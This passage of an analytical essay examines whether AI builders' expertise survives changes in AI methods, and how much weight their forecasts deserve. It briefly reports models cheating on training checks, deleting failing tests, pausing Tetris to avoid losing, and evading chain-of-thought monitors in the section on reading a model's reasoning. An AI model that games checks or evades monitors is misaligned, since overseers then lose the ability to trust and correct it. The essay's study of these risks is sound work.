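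Scaffolds still help on longer and less familiar work. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, where the model must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Using Claude Code as the scaffold raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 52.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.8, but only the latest models gained consistently from a complex scaffold. All the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have increased the benefit of the scaffold.

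Some parts of a scaffold have also kept their value better than others. On ProgramBench, specialised helpers for jobs such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points, while automatically shortening the conversation lowered it by 4.9, probably because details of the requirements were lost. Shortening made sense when models could read only a little at a time, and it can still help such models. Liu and Han cite a package of this kind that nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could read only 20,000 tokens.

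A scaffold built for one test can also beat a general one with a recent model. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, his general agent did worse than one organised for these games, though the specialised agent had no extra information about the rules. Making his program restart a lost game automatically, instead of leaving that to the model, was enough to recover between a third and 60% of the gap, even though the model had already been told when to restart. The better scores took more computation, which may explain part of the gain.

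A scaffold expert's knowledge of what a model gets wrong therefore expires quickly, but experts can gain new knowledge of this kind each time people try harder tasks. It doesn't transfer well between models either. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changes from one test to another. In Liu and Han's runs, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model but trailed by 8 to 9 with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit.

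### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

When Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg chose 50 billion weights for their model, they were applying the most valued expertise of the time, which was knowledge of scaling laws. These are curves that builders fitted to the results of training several small models, then used to predict how well a much larger one would do. The team followed a scaling law from 2022 that showed how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text.

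From late 2024, developers put much more of their computation into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They also let models write longer reasoning for each answer, which used more computation. Someone who knew only how to plan a pretraining run could no longer predict how good the finished system would be.

Nobody had an equally reliable curve for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) called the practice "more art than science" and set out to borrow the method from pretraining. It fits the share of problems solved, *R*, to the computation spent, *C*:

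R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share of problems the model solves before reinforcement learning, A is the highest share it can reach, C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the model solves 40% of problems at C_mid, 50% at three times as much computation and 56% at nine times. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched its final result.

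Researchers still predicted large runs from small ones, but they needed new curves to do it. Pretraining also still matters. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's pretraining loss (the logarithm of the perplexity that IBM's speech group introduced) strongly predicted how many problems it could solve after reinforcement learning. The study covered one controlled domain, and the link may be weaker in commercial models.

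Models now learn to produce reasoning steps through reinforcement learning, so much of the skill in writing chain-of-thought examples is obsolete. The same change made older expertise in reinforcement learning more valuable.

### What has lasted

Knowledge of how transformers behave has stayed useful since 2017. Splitting the training of one model across hundreds or thousands of chips is also a durable skill, since large reinforcement learning runs need it as much as pretraining does. Shared software now handles part of this work. Wu and colleagues say that code from the BLOOM project helped a moderately sized team train a competitive model.

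Choosing and cleaning data is still a valuable skill, though the kind of data has changed. Bloomberg's team removed duplicates from its archive, while builders using reinforcement learning need problems with reliable automatic checks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) predicts that complex scaffolds will matter less as models improve, and focuses instead on training examples for command-line tasks. This prediction comes from people who build datasets, but the bug-fixing results above give it some support.

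### A shift or ordinary wear

Most of this is ordinary turnover within the same basic methods. Builders still pretrain transformers and judge them by the share of unseen tasks they complete. Prompt tricks and scaffolds expired one model generation at a time, and users could usually check within a day whether they still worked.

The move to reinforcement learning is the hardest change to classify. It resembles the architectural changes that Henderson and Clark described, because the main parts were familiar but the relation between them changed. Pretraining had been most of the work and became its first stage. Engineers at Kasper Instruments misjudged a change of that kind. Language-model builders seem to have adapted faster, perhaps because the new systems' scores were public within weeks. Calling the move a paradigm shift would overstate the change, because pretraining skill still largely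 determines what reinforcement learning can achieve.

Wear lowers the estimate from the retention formula, which assumed that an expert loses nothing until a shift arrives. Suppose that a fifth of a builder's knowledge is about the quirks of current models and is useless within two years, and that this fifth is part of the 70% a shift would destroy. With one shift a decade on average, expected retention after two years is then about 0.71, not 0.87. The fifth is a guess. It would be much higher for someone hired only to word prompts, and probably lower for someone who runs training across thousands of chips.

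## Would today's knowledge carry over to successor systems?

Most of the skills that have become obsolete since 2020 concerned particular models. Builders could lose much more of their expertise if successor systems, those that come after today's large language models, use different methods. Researchers disagree about whether they will. Some expect larger or better-trained versions of current models, others expect a different kind of learning, and a third group thinks the main change will be that AI systems do most of the building.

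### Continuity

In November 2016, months before Google introduced the transformer, the researcher Paul Christiano argued for planning around continuity in AI methods. He worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and asked whether anyone could usefully study it before knowing what advanced AI would look like. He considered the possibility of "prosaic" AGI, which would require no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do.

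Christiano put the chance that AGI would be built with existing techniques above 10%. His main evidence was the pattern Sutton later called the bitter lesson. He thought work on such systems would keep much of its value even if AGI took another form, because its builders would probably still use many of the same techniques and meet some of the same problems.

He also gave an upper bound on how much productivity researchers lose by not knowing the details. Suppose they can list the possible designs, the most likely has probability *p*, and work on one design is useless for the others. Someone who works on the most likely design does useful work with probability *p*, so knowing the right design in advance would make that person at most 1/*p* times as productive. With four equally likely designs, the factor is four. The bound holds only if the true design is on the list, and a surprising one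 wouldn't be.

Christiano thought a prosaic system of superhuman ability would most likely come from reinforcement learning, but the big advances of the next several years came from pretraining on text. He also wrote that builders could train a system to score well on something easy to measure, but had no way to make it pursue what people actually want. That concern held up better than his forecast, and it became a practical problem when developers turned to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, notes that some early training tasks had faults that let models succeed by lying and cheating.

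OpenAI's published plans are consistent with successor systems using methods similar to today's, at least for the next couple of years. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Eighteen months is very little time for a new method to mature, given that it took about two decades in vision and neural translation. OpenAI also calls it a core goal to keep its models' written reasoning open to checking, which would make little sense if it expected successors to stop reasoning in text.

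Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects a break with current methods, thinks many of his colleagues assume continuity without arguing for it. He says that, if asked, they agree algorithms may change before AGI arrives, but answer every other question as if algorithms won't change. He guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superhuman AI.

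### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton expect a sharp change in where AI systems get their knowledge. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human-made data that could still improve a strong model. That data also lacks theorems and discoveries that are still unknown. Imitating people can therefore make a system competent at many tasks, but probably not superhuman at the important ones.

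Silver and Sutton's alternative is an agent that acts, observes the results and learns from them, so its data improve as it does. They give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. They want future agents to learn this way outside mathematics, over months or years, with rewards based on measured consequences. For example, the person who ate a cake would report whether it was good, instead of an expert judging the recipe in advance.

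Such a change would bring older expertise back into use. Developers of language models could skip several standard ideas from reinforcement learning, because human raters and human text did the same work. One of these ideas is the value function, a running forecast of how well things will turn out in the end. In chess, a program that had to wait for the result of the game would learn slowly. With a value function, it can learn from each move:

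learning signal = forecast after the move − forecast before it

If capturing a piece raises the forecast chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 (invented numbers), the program receives a signal of +0.1 and becomes more likely to make such moves. Sutton helped invent this method, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. Silver and Sutton also think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. So the change they describe would hurt specialists in collecting human text far more than it would hurt people who know how to train large networks.

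Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), so investors at least take the idea seriously.

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton calls it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He says they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be one more instance of the lesson. Sutton has a reputation for saying that language models ignore the lesson, but the phrase "LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled" is Patel's.

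Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and doesn't change when events turn out differently. Patel replied that a model trained on mathematics problems does have the goal of getting them right. He added that people who favour language models agree that most future computation will go into learning from experience, but want to start from a language model. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because people get locked into it.

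It is too strong to say that Sutton's bitter lesson always holds. AlphaZero supports it, but Stockfish gained at first from combining its hand-written evaluation with a neural network, and reinforcement learning has worked better on models with better pretraining. Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and needn't apply to the next 70.

Yann LeCun, the pioneer of convolutional networks, would change what the system predicts. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes building AI around a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. The network would learn mostly from observation, such as video, and would predict a summary of the next moment rather than every pixel. The system would plan by trying out actions in its world model and choosing those with the best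 predicted results.

Patel's reply to Sutton also applies here. He argued that predicting trillions of words already forces a language model to build a good model of the world. Sutton disagreed, saying that the words show only how people describe the world. If LeCun is right, skill with text would lose much of its value, but skill with transformers might not, since the prototypes his group at Meta built on LeCun's idea are transformers.

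### Brain-like AI

Byrnes expects a bigger change than the move from recurrent networks to transformers. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that AGI will use the same learning tricks as the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as about 100 million repeating units that run more or less the same learning algorithm. The algorithm's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it let people invent farming and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered, and that language models lack it.

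Much of what builders know about scale would then be useless. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4 (he cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4). In his view, the curves that relate computation to performance in today's models are irrelevant to such a system. He also thinks getting from a version clearly relevant to AGI to one that far surpasses people would take at most about 30 person-years of work. He thinks the new method is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

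His argument about behaviour is more detailed. A language model gets most of its ability from imitation, because pretraining turns "a person wrote this here" directly into "write this here". Byrnes illustrates this with a difficult proof and probabilities that he says are partly made up:

| Stage of training | Chance of writing a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
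| After training on people's preferences | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 30% |

Counted in factors of ten, pretraining supplies 47 of about 49.5, or 95%. That is slightly below the 99% Byrnes gives, but it supports his point. However, the last 5% raises a model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to nearly a third, so users would notice that part most.

In Byrnes's view, imitation is also why current models mostly seem nice. When people write kindly, they usually aren't hiding a plan to betray the reader, and a model that imitates them picks this up. A brain-like system would learn only from rewards. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but that wouldn't make it care about queueing politely. Its good behaviour could be a means to something else, so people would learn little about it from experience with well-behaved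 language models.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from the same online community, goes further. It agrees that language models contain no hidden scheming agent, but argues that this is a sign they can't become AGI.

Even Byrnes expects some of today's knowledge to carry over. He considers brain-like AI a kind of machine learning and expects it to be less like a language model than like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned its own model of each game. Problems that reinforcement learning researchers studied in the 2010s would return. For example, one program of that era learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. People who understand why such things happen would have more useful experience than people who write prompts.

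The first long reply to Byrnes's post makes the best case that builders would have time to adapt. Weaker versions of a new method would come first, and developers would combine them with language models and with imitation. A simple core idea also doesn't guarantee quick progress. The basic recipe for a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but getting from there to today's models took years of work. The reply also estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

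Byrnes answers that he can't see what would slow the new method down once it starts to work. But he doesn't argue for the premise that language models will fall short, and writes that we'll find out "quite soon". The brain shows that another algorithm exists, but not that it would run on one graphics card or that anyone will find it before language models reach AGI. The history of computer vision also favours the reply, because people could learn about convolutional networks long before they became dominant.

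### AI systems that build their successors

If AI systems do most of the work of designing and training their successors, builders' knowledge loses value mainly through automation, as with the translation of COBOL programs.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that the term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI based its claim on its own measurements, and people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports how many workdays of research its agents do, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this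 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

Both companies benefit from seeming to be ahead, so these figures need outside confirmation. But they aren't simply advertising, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote at about the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers and that he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

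The outside evidence so far is against rapid acceleration in AI research. In a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI systems can do, found that the best score on its overall index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and later models have kept roughly to that rate. If AI research had sped up greatly, the rise should have steepened, although better research may take time to produce better models. Silver and Sutton mention another limit, which is that learning from physical events, such as a drug trial, takes as long as the events themselves.

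If AI speeds up research, paradigm shifts could also come more often, and expertise would then lose value because methods change as well as because tasks are automated. Assuming 70% of knowledge is specific to the paradigm, the retention formula gives an expected retention after five years of 0.72 with one shift a decade and 0.46 with three.

Automated AI research could also weaken the bitter lesson. Hand-built knowledge has lost out partly because the number of human researchers grows much more slowly than computation. Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still hold once millions of AI researchers could do the patient, specialised work. Sutton doubted that the question made sense, since AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by learning without help from others.

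Byrnes expects less from automation. He sees language models, like PyTorch (a free toolkit for building neural networks), as a useful aid to the people who will find the next method.

### Which knowledge would last

The entries in this table are inferences from the arguments for each view, and nobody can test them yet.

| Knowledge | Continuity | Learning from experience | Brain-like AI | Built by AI |
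|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of current models | Expires with each generation | Expires | Expires | AI systems can learn it themselves |
| Pretraining on text | Stays useful | Useful at the start, if at all | Nearly worthless | Useful, but few people need it |
| Training across thousands of chips | Stays useful | Stays useful | Much less useful | Useful, but few people need it |
| Older reinforcement learning | Some use | Gains value | Gains value | Depends on the methods AI systems choose |
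| Testing | Stays useful | Needs new methods | Needs new methods quickly | Gains value |

Testing kept its value through every earlier change, but it would be less reliable for systems that keep learning. Testing on held-out data assumes that people use the same system that was tested. Byrnes points out that a continuously learning system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Builders would still need to keep test data away from the system, but its scores would soon go out of date.

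### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers check today's reasoning models partly by reading what the models write before they act, a method called chain-of-thought monitoring. If a coding model writes that it will delete a failing test so that the program appears to work, a monitor, usually another language model, can flag this before any harm is done. The method works because the model relies on the steps it writes down, and because pretraining on human text gives the words roughly their ordinary meaning. In a 2025 paper, Pachocki, other OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

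Monitoring a model's reasoning has already become less reliable. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. It found that models like Astra could evade its monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These are OpenAI's own results, but it has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

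Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before writing the next piece of text. This lets a model do more of its work without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), alarmed safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily blame the loops for Astra's results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

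Even with full continuity, one design choice could make this skill obsolete while nearly everything builders know about pretraining still applies. Its future depends partly on what a few companies decide, much as Flash's future depended on Apple.

If Silver and Sutton are right, the skill would probably become obsolete anyway. They think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect systems that learn for themselves to find better ones. They acknowledge that such systems may be harder to interpret. But an agent with a world model would also predict the results of its actions, such as how a user's heart rate will respond to a new exercise plan. If builders could decode those predictions, they could instead compare them with what happened.

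Builders would learn much less from reading the words of Byrnes's brain-like AI. The system would choose its words for their effects, like any other action, so a reassuring explanation would be weak evidence of good intentions.

If AI systems do most of the research, they will produce far more written reasoning than people can read. Monitors already do most of this reading, so the human skill that matters is finding out when a monitor fails. OpenAI tested Astra's monitor by telling the model to evade it. That test doesn't require the reasoning to be in English, so builders could use it on any successor that follows instructions and has a monitor.

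## Should past displacement lower trust in today's builders?

Governments and journalists often ask the people who build today's language models what later systems will be able to do and how dangerous they will be. The history of displaced methods suggests an argument for discounting the answers:

1. In past paradigm shifts, hands-on expertise lost much of its value.
2. The systems that follow today's language models may bring another such shift.
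3. Builders' judgements about those systems rest on hands-on expertise with today's.
4. So those judgements deserve less weight than the builders' present skill would suggest.

Writers on AI have mostly defended parts of this argument. Sutton comes closest to the third step when he says that researchers become committed to whatever they have invested in. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a forum essay, objects to "the undue weight given to technical experts' perspectives" on AI's broad effects. It argues that a historian such as Yuval Noah Harari may judge these effects better, because building systems and understanding their consequences take different skills. That would be a reason to discount builders' views on those effects even if AI methods never changed again. In a reply, one reader asks for examples, other than the printing press, of inventions whose consequences outsiders predicted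 better. The history of AI methods can't provide any, since it is mostly about which systems worked.

*Intuitions by ML researchers may get progressively worse* gives another reason that expertise may lose value, even without a paradigm shift. Spending on the largest systems grows faster than the typical machine learning (ML) researcher's budget, so the systems that researcher works with resemble the best ones less and less. The post, presented as a sketch, uses a doubling time of six or ten months for the largest systems, which would make them grow 1,024-fold or 64-fold over five years. A researcher whose budget doubled every two years (a rate invented for illustration) would fall behind by a factor of about 180 or 11. This applies much more to university researchers than to builders at the leading companies, who work on the largest systems.

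The argument also has a gap, because a skill can lose its usefulness without making its holder's opinions worse evidence. A specialist in SIFT features whose skill stopped being useful in 2012 could still have forecast the next ten years of computer vision well. The direct evidence is the record of forecasts, which is much smaller than the record of displaced skills. It includes Koehn's expectation in 2009 that syntax was the future of translation, the 2022 survey in which half the language researchers expected to need explicit linguistic structure, and a few recollections.

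### Laudan's list of failed theories

Philosophers of science have long disputed a similar argument about theories. Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) lists a dozen theories that once worked well but whose central objects, as far as we can now tell, never existed. These objects include the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off) and the ether thought to carry light waves. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory that got its basic objects right, one could find half a dozen that didn't.

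Readers often take Laudan to conclude that today's theories are probably false too, an argument called the pessimistic induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes this reading as popular but disputed. In the 1981 paper, Laudan mainly attacks the claim that a theory's success is good evidence that it is approximately true. He points out that geology was a successful science between 1920 and 1960, although geologists wrongly believed that continents don't move sideways. The theory that continents do move had been strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years.

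Laudan's actual claim fits builders better than the popular version does. A method is neither true nor false, and a displaced one still works as well as it ever did. But Laudan's examples are a reason to be wary of inferring that someone skilled with the best current method understands what makes AI systems work in general. Neural networks in the early 2000s were in roughly the same position as continental drift in the 1930s, out of favor with most researchers but later widely accepted.

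The list is weak evidence because, as Mizrahi objects in *Historical Inductions*, hand-picked failures can't show how often theories fail, just as a few smokers without lung cancer can't show that smoking is harmless. In an earlier study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mizrahi collected 124 instances of "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating the rest. That sample is doubtful too, because theories that are still taught probably appear more often in such sources, and an accepted theory can still be false.

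*Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* covers more than 750 major discoveries, including all that won Nobel Prizes, so it does not single out failures. It reports that scientists have not completely abandoned any major method or instrument used across fields, such as statistics or X-ray methods. But prize committees select successes, and complete abandonment is a demanding test of displacement. Even the rules of expert systems don't meet it, because business software still uses them.

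The familiar AI cases were selected in the same kind of way as Laudan's, since hardly anyone writes about the times established researchers were right to dismiss a new method.

Some philosophers argue that most scientific theories date from the twentieth century and are still accepted, so old failures are weak evidence against current theories. This argument doesn't help AI builders, because most of the changes in method in language processing since 1990 are recent.

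### How rare success distorts the record

Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, consider the charge that the pessimistic induction and the main argument against it share an error, which is to ignore how common true theories are in the first place. A similar error is easy to make with experts. Suppose that 100 new methods appear and only five turn out to be much better than the established one. An expert judges all of them, with these invented results:

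| | Method succeeds | Method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert doubts it | 3 | 90 |
| Expert backs it | 2 | 5 |

The expert's doubts are right 90 times out of 93. A method the expert backs is about nine times as likely to succeed as one the expert doubts (2 in 7 against 3 in 93), so the expert's opinion is informative. But the expert doubted three of the five methods that succeeded, and people remember those mistakes.

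A funder sorting through a hundred proposals should listen to this expert, but someone who wants to know whether a paradigm shift is coming should give more weight to the three misses and shouldn't be reassured by the expert's doubt. Nobody has compiled such a table for real AI researchers, because nobody kept a list of the doubts that proved right.

### What survives a change of theory

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall proposed an answer to the pessimistic induction, called structural realism, which revived an idea of the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. When a theory falls, its picture of the world may go, but its mathematical structure tends to survive in the next theory. The standard example is Augustin Fresnel's work on light in the early nineteenth century. For light that strikes glass head-on from air, his equations give

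share reflected = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

where *n* is the glass's refractive index, a measure of how strongly it bends light. With *n* = 1.5 the share is 0.04. Fresnel thought of light as vibrations in an ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory describes it with electric and magnetic fields, and the answer is still 4%. A physicist in 1830 would have done well to trust the equation and badly to trust the ether.

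Magnus and Callender claimed that structural realism loses its rationale if both of its supporting arguments are fallacious. Worrall rejects the charge in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*. Whoever is right, structural realism suggests a useful question about builders, which is what part of their expertise survives a change in methods, as Fresnel's equations survived a change in the theory of light.

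The closest counterpart is probably the quantity that a language model estimates. IBM's trigram model and a modern pretrained transformer both give the probability of the next word given earlier ones, and builders can measure both by perplexity, although the method has changed from counts in a table to billions of trained weights. Another candidate is the relation between resources and results. Och's 2005 chart showed a similar gain for each doubling of training text, and builders of neural networks later found regular curves too, with completely different numbers. In both cases, performance was predictable from scale.

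*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that benchmarking, or scoring systems on common tests, set the stage for the deep learning revolution. AlexNet's result could change minds in 2012 because both supporters and skeptics of neural networks already accepted the test.

If the analogy holds, a builder's report of a measured relation, such as how much the error falls when the data double, should survive a shift better than the builder's explanation of it. But the philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that arguments of Worrall's kind rely on hindsight. We use our present theory to decide which parts of the old one were right, so the right parts turn out to be the ones we kept. The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies that scientists can identify what made a theory succeed without consulting its successor. Einstein could credit Newton's law of attraction with explaining 531 arcseconds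 per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit before he explained the remainder himself.

Builders can do what Psillos recommends by removing a part of a system and measuring the loss, but this doesn't tell them what will last. In 2019 Stockfish would have played much worse without its hand-written evaluation, yet deleting it four years later lowered its rating by about two points. A new theory in physics has to reproduce the old one's correct predictions, which gives scientists a reason to keep the old equations. A new AI system only has to score higher, and may do so without any of its predecessor's parts. Laudan doubted that even scientists try to keep much of an older theory. As far as he knew, nobody had ever criticised the wave theory of light for dropping the mechanisms of the earlier particle theory.

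### Being on the winning side last time

Today's builders could answer that, unlike the people who wrote grammar rules or chess evaluation terms, they specialise in general methods, the kind that replaced that work. The philosopher Mary Hesse held, in her "principle of no privilege", that our own theories are as open to radical change as past ones, so builders who claim an exemption need to justify it.

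Past shifts have displaced not only domain knowledge but also specialists in general methods, such as the builders of statistical translators and, in large-scale vision, of convolutional networks. Specialising in general methods is therefore not a good reason to discount past displacement. The winners of one shift do seem to keep more of their expertise in the next, since they know about training, data and tests. In the retention formula, a smaller share of their expertise is paradigm-specific, but they face paradigm shifts no less often.

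The people who foresaw the shifts were often builders themselves, from rival schools, such as LeCun, Hinton and Jelinek. So these cases give no reason to think building AI makes someone a bad judge of its future. But members of rival schools are no more reliable as guides. Cyc's builders and the enthusiasts for case-based reasoning also thought they had the method of the future. Sutton and LeCun both expect something to overtake language models, but they disagree about what it will be.

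Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine alternatives that the evidence supported just as well. Mizrahi replies that Stanford's eight episodes are too few and were hand-picked. In AI, the problem has usually been that researchers underrated alternatives they had long known about, such as neural networks. If that pattern continues, the next method may already be among the ideas that most builders consider unpromising. Asking builders to list rival methods could then be more useful than asking them to rank the methods.

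Much of the evidence for a coming shift also comes from AI researchers. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports on a 2025 panel for the field's main professional association. The panel drew on hundreds of researchers, who were sceptical that current approaches lead to AGI. If past displacement makes researchers poor judges of successor systems, their scepticism should count for less too, which removes part of the case for discounting their judgment. The frequency of past shifts is then better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

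### Wrong about methods, wrong about dangers

Nearly all the documented mistakes are about which method would work. Builders have no comparable record of judging how dangerous a future system would be, partly because earlier systems could do little harm. The vision researchers who doubted AlexNet misjudged its accuracy on photographs, which is weak evidence about how well they would have judged whether a system might deceive its testers.

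When builders were wrong, they usually seem to have expected too much of their own method and too little of a rival's. Lenat overrated Cyc, Minsky and Papert underrated multi-layer networks, and Bob Moore underrated Jelinek's statistics. Jelinek's own group was an exception, since it kept expecting grammar to beat its trigrams. If the tendency is real, builders of language models today probably overrate what their models will become and underrate other approaches.

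Someone who overrates language models may overstate the harm they could do, but may also underestimate the danger by being too confident in the techniques for controlling them. A builder who considers a rival approach a dead end has probably not thought much about its risks.

Some judgements about danger concern companies and hardly depend on the method, such as whether a company will release a system before finishing its tests because a competitor is about to release one. Builders who have watched such decisions know something about them that the next paradigm shift won't make obsolete.

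### Who else the discount applies to

How much to discount a judgement depends on the evidence behind it, whatever its conclusion. A builder who says a system ten years away will be safe because today's models mostly behave well is extrapolating from today's models, and so is one who says it will be dangerous because today's models cheat on tests. Both judgements should get less weight, as should those of safety researchers who study only current models, including specialists in reading models' written reasoning.

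The same concern applies to critics. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini compares the most common criticism of language models to saying that a taller tower gets you closer to the moon, and a hot-air balloon closer still, but neither will ever get you there. Critics may be right that language models have such a limit. But a critic trained in an earlier paradigm has already been through a shift in methods, so their loss of relevant knowledge is no longer just a forecast.

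Other critics say that AGI needs a new paradigm and conclude that it must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that this wouldn't follow even if language models could never become AGI, because the timing depends on how much of a new paradigm is needed. Knowing the flaws of present systems gives little support to the belief that a new paradigm is distant, because that belief is about their successors.

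Trusting builders less is not a reason to trust anyone else more. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports a survey whose respondents, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and AI researchers, put the chance of the technology leaders' rapid-progress scenario at 23%. Discounting the leaders' view doesn't make that estimate correct. Many of the respondents have the same sort of expertise as the leaders, so the same discount applies to them. The economists lack that expertise and would need a good record or a good argument of their own. IBM's outsiders beat the speech specialists because they knew information theory, not because they didn't know phonetics.

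Agreement among builders also counts for less than their numbers suggest. If *n* people have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 100 builders and ρ = 0.5, an invented figure, that is about two. Builders who all learned on pretrained transformers probably do share many of their errors about anything else.

Past displacement is no reason to discount evidence that other people can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pessimistic induction makes both today's evidence and the search for evidence irrelevant. Lowering trust in builders across the board would have the same fault. When a builder publishes an experiment that others can repeat, they can judge it for themselves and need to trust the builder only about what the result implies for future systems.

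### Three claims from one builder

The retention formula, 1 − s(1 − e^(−hT)), can turn this into rough weights. *s* has to describe the knowledge behind one particular claim, not everything the builder knows. *T* is the number of years until the system being forecast, and *h* is still the yearly rate of paradigm shifts. The formula assumes that the expert learns nothing new. That was a weakness for predicting careers, but it is right here because a forecast made today can't draw on what the forecaster learns later.

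Suppose a builder of language models makes three claims:

- **Next year's model** will improve at programming about as much as this year's did. *T* is 1. Most of the knowledge behind the claim concerns current models, so take *s* = 0.7.
- **A known training failure** will recur: if an automatic check has a loophole, training against it will produce a system that uses the loophole. Game-playing programs did this in the 2010s and language models have done it since, so the claim has already survived one change of method. Take *s* = 0.2, for any system trained on scores ten years from now.
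- **A system ten years away** will, or won't, try to deceive the people who test it. If the builder's reasons come almost entirely from watching language models, take *s* = 0.9.

Alexander's essay lists landmarks in the development of modern language models, which give a range for *h*. After the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, it lists modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. That is four landmarks in 57 years, or 0.07 a year, but the last three came in the 14 years after 2010, or 0.21 a year. The higher figure probably overstates the risk, because most earlier expertise stayed in use after the last two changes.

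| Claim | h = 0.07 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's model | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Known training failure, ten years on | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| System ten years away | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

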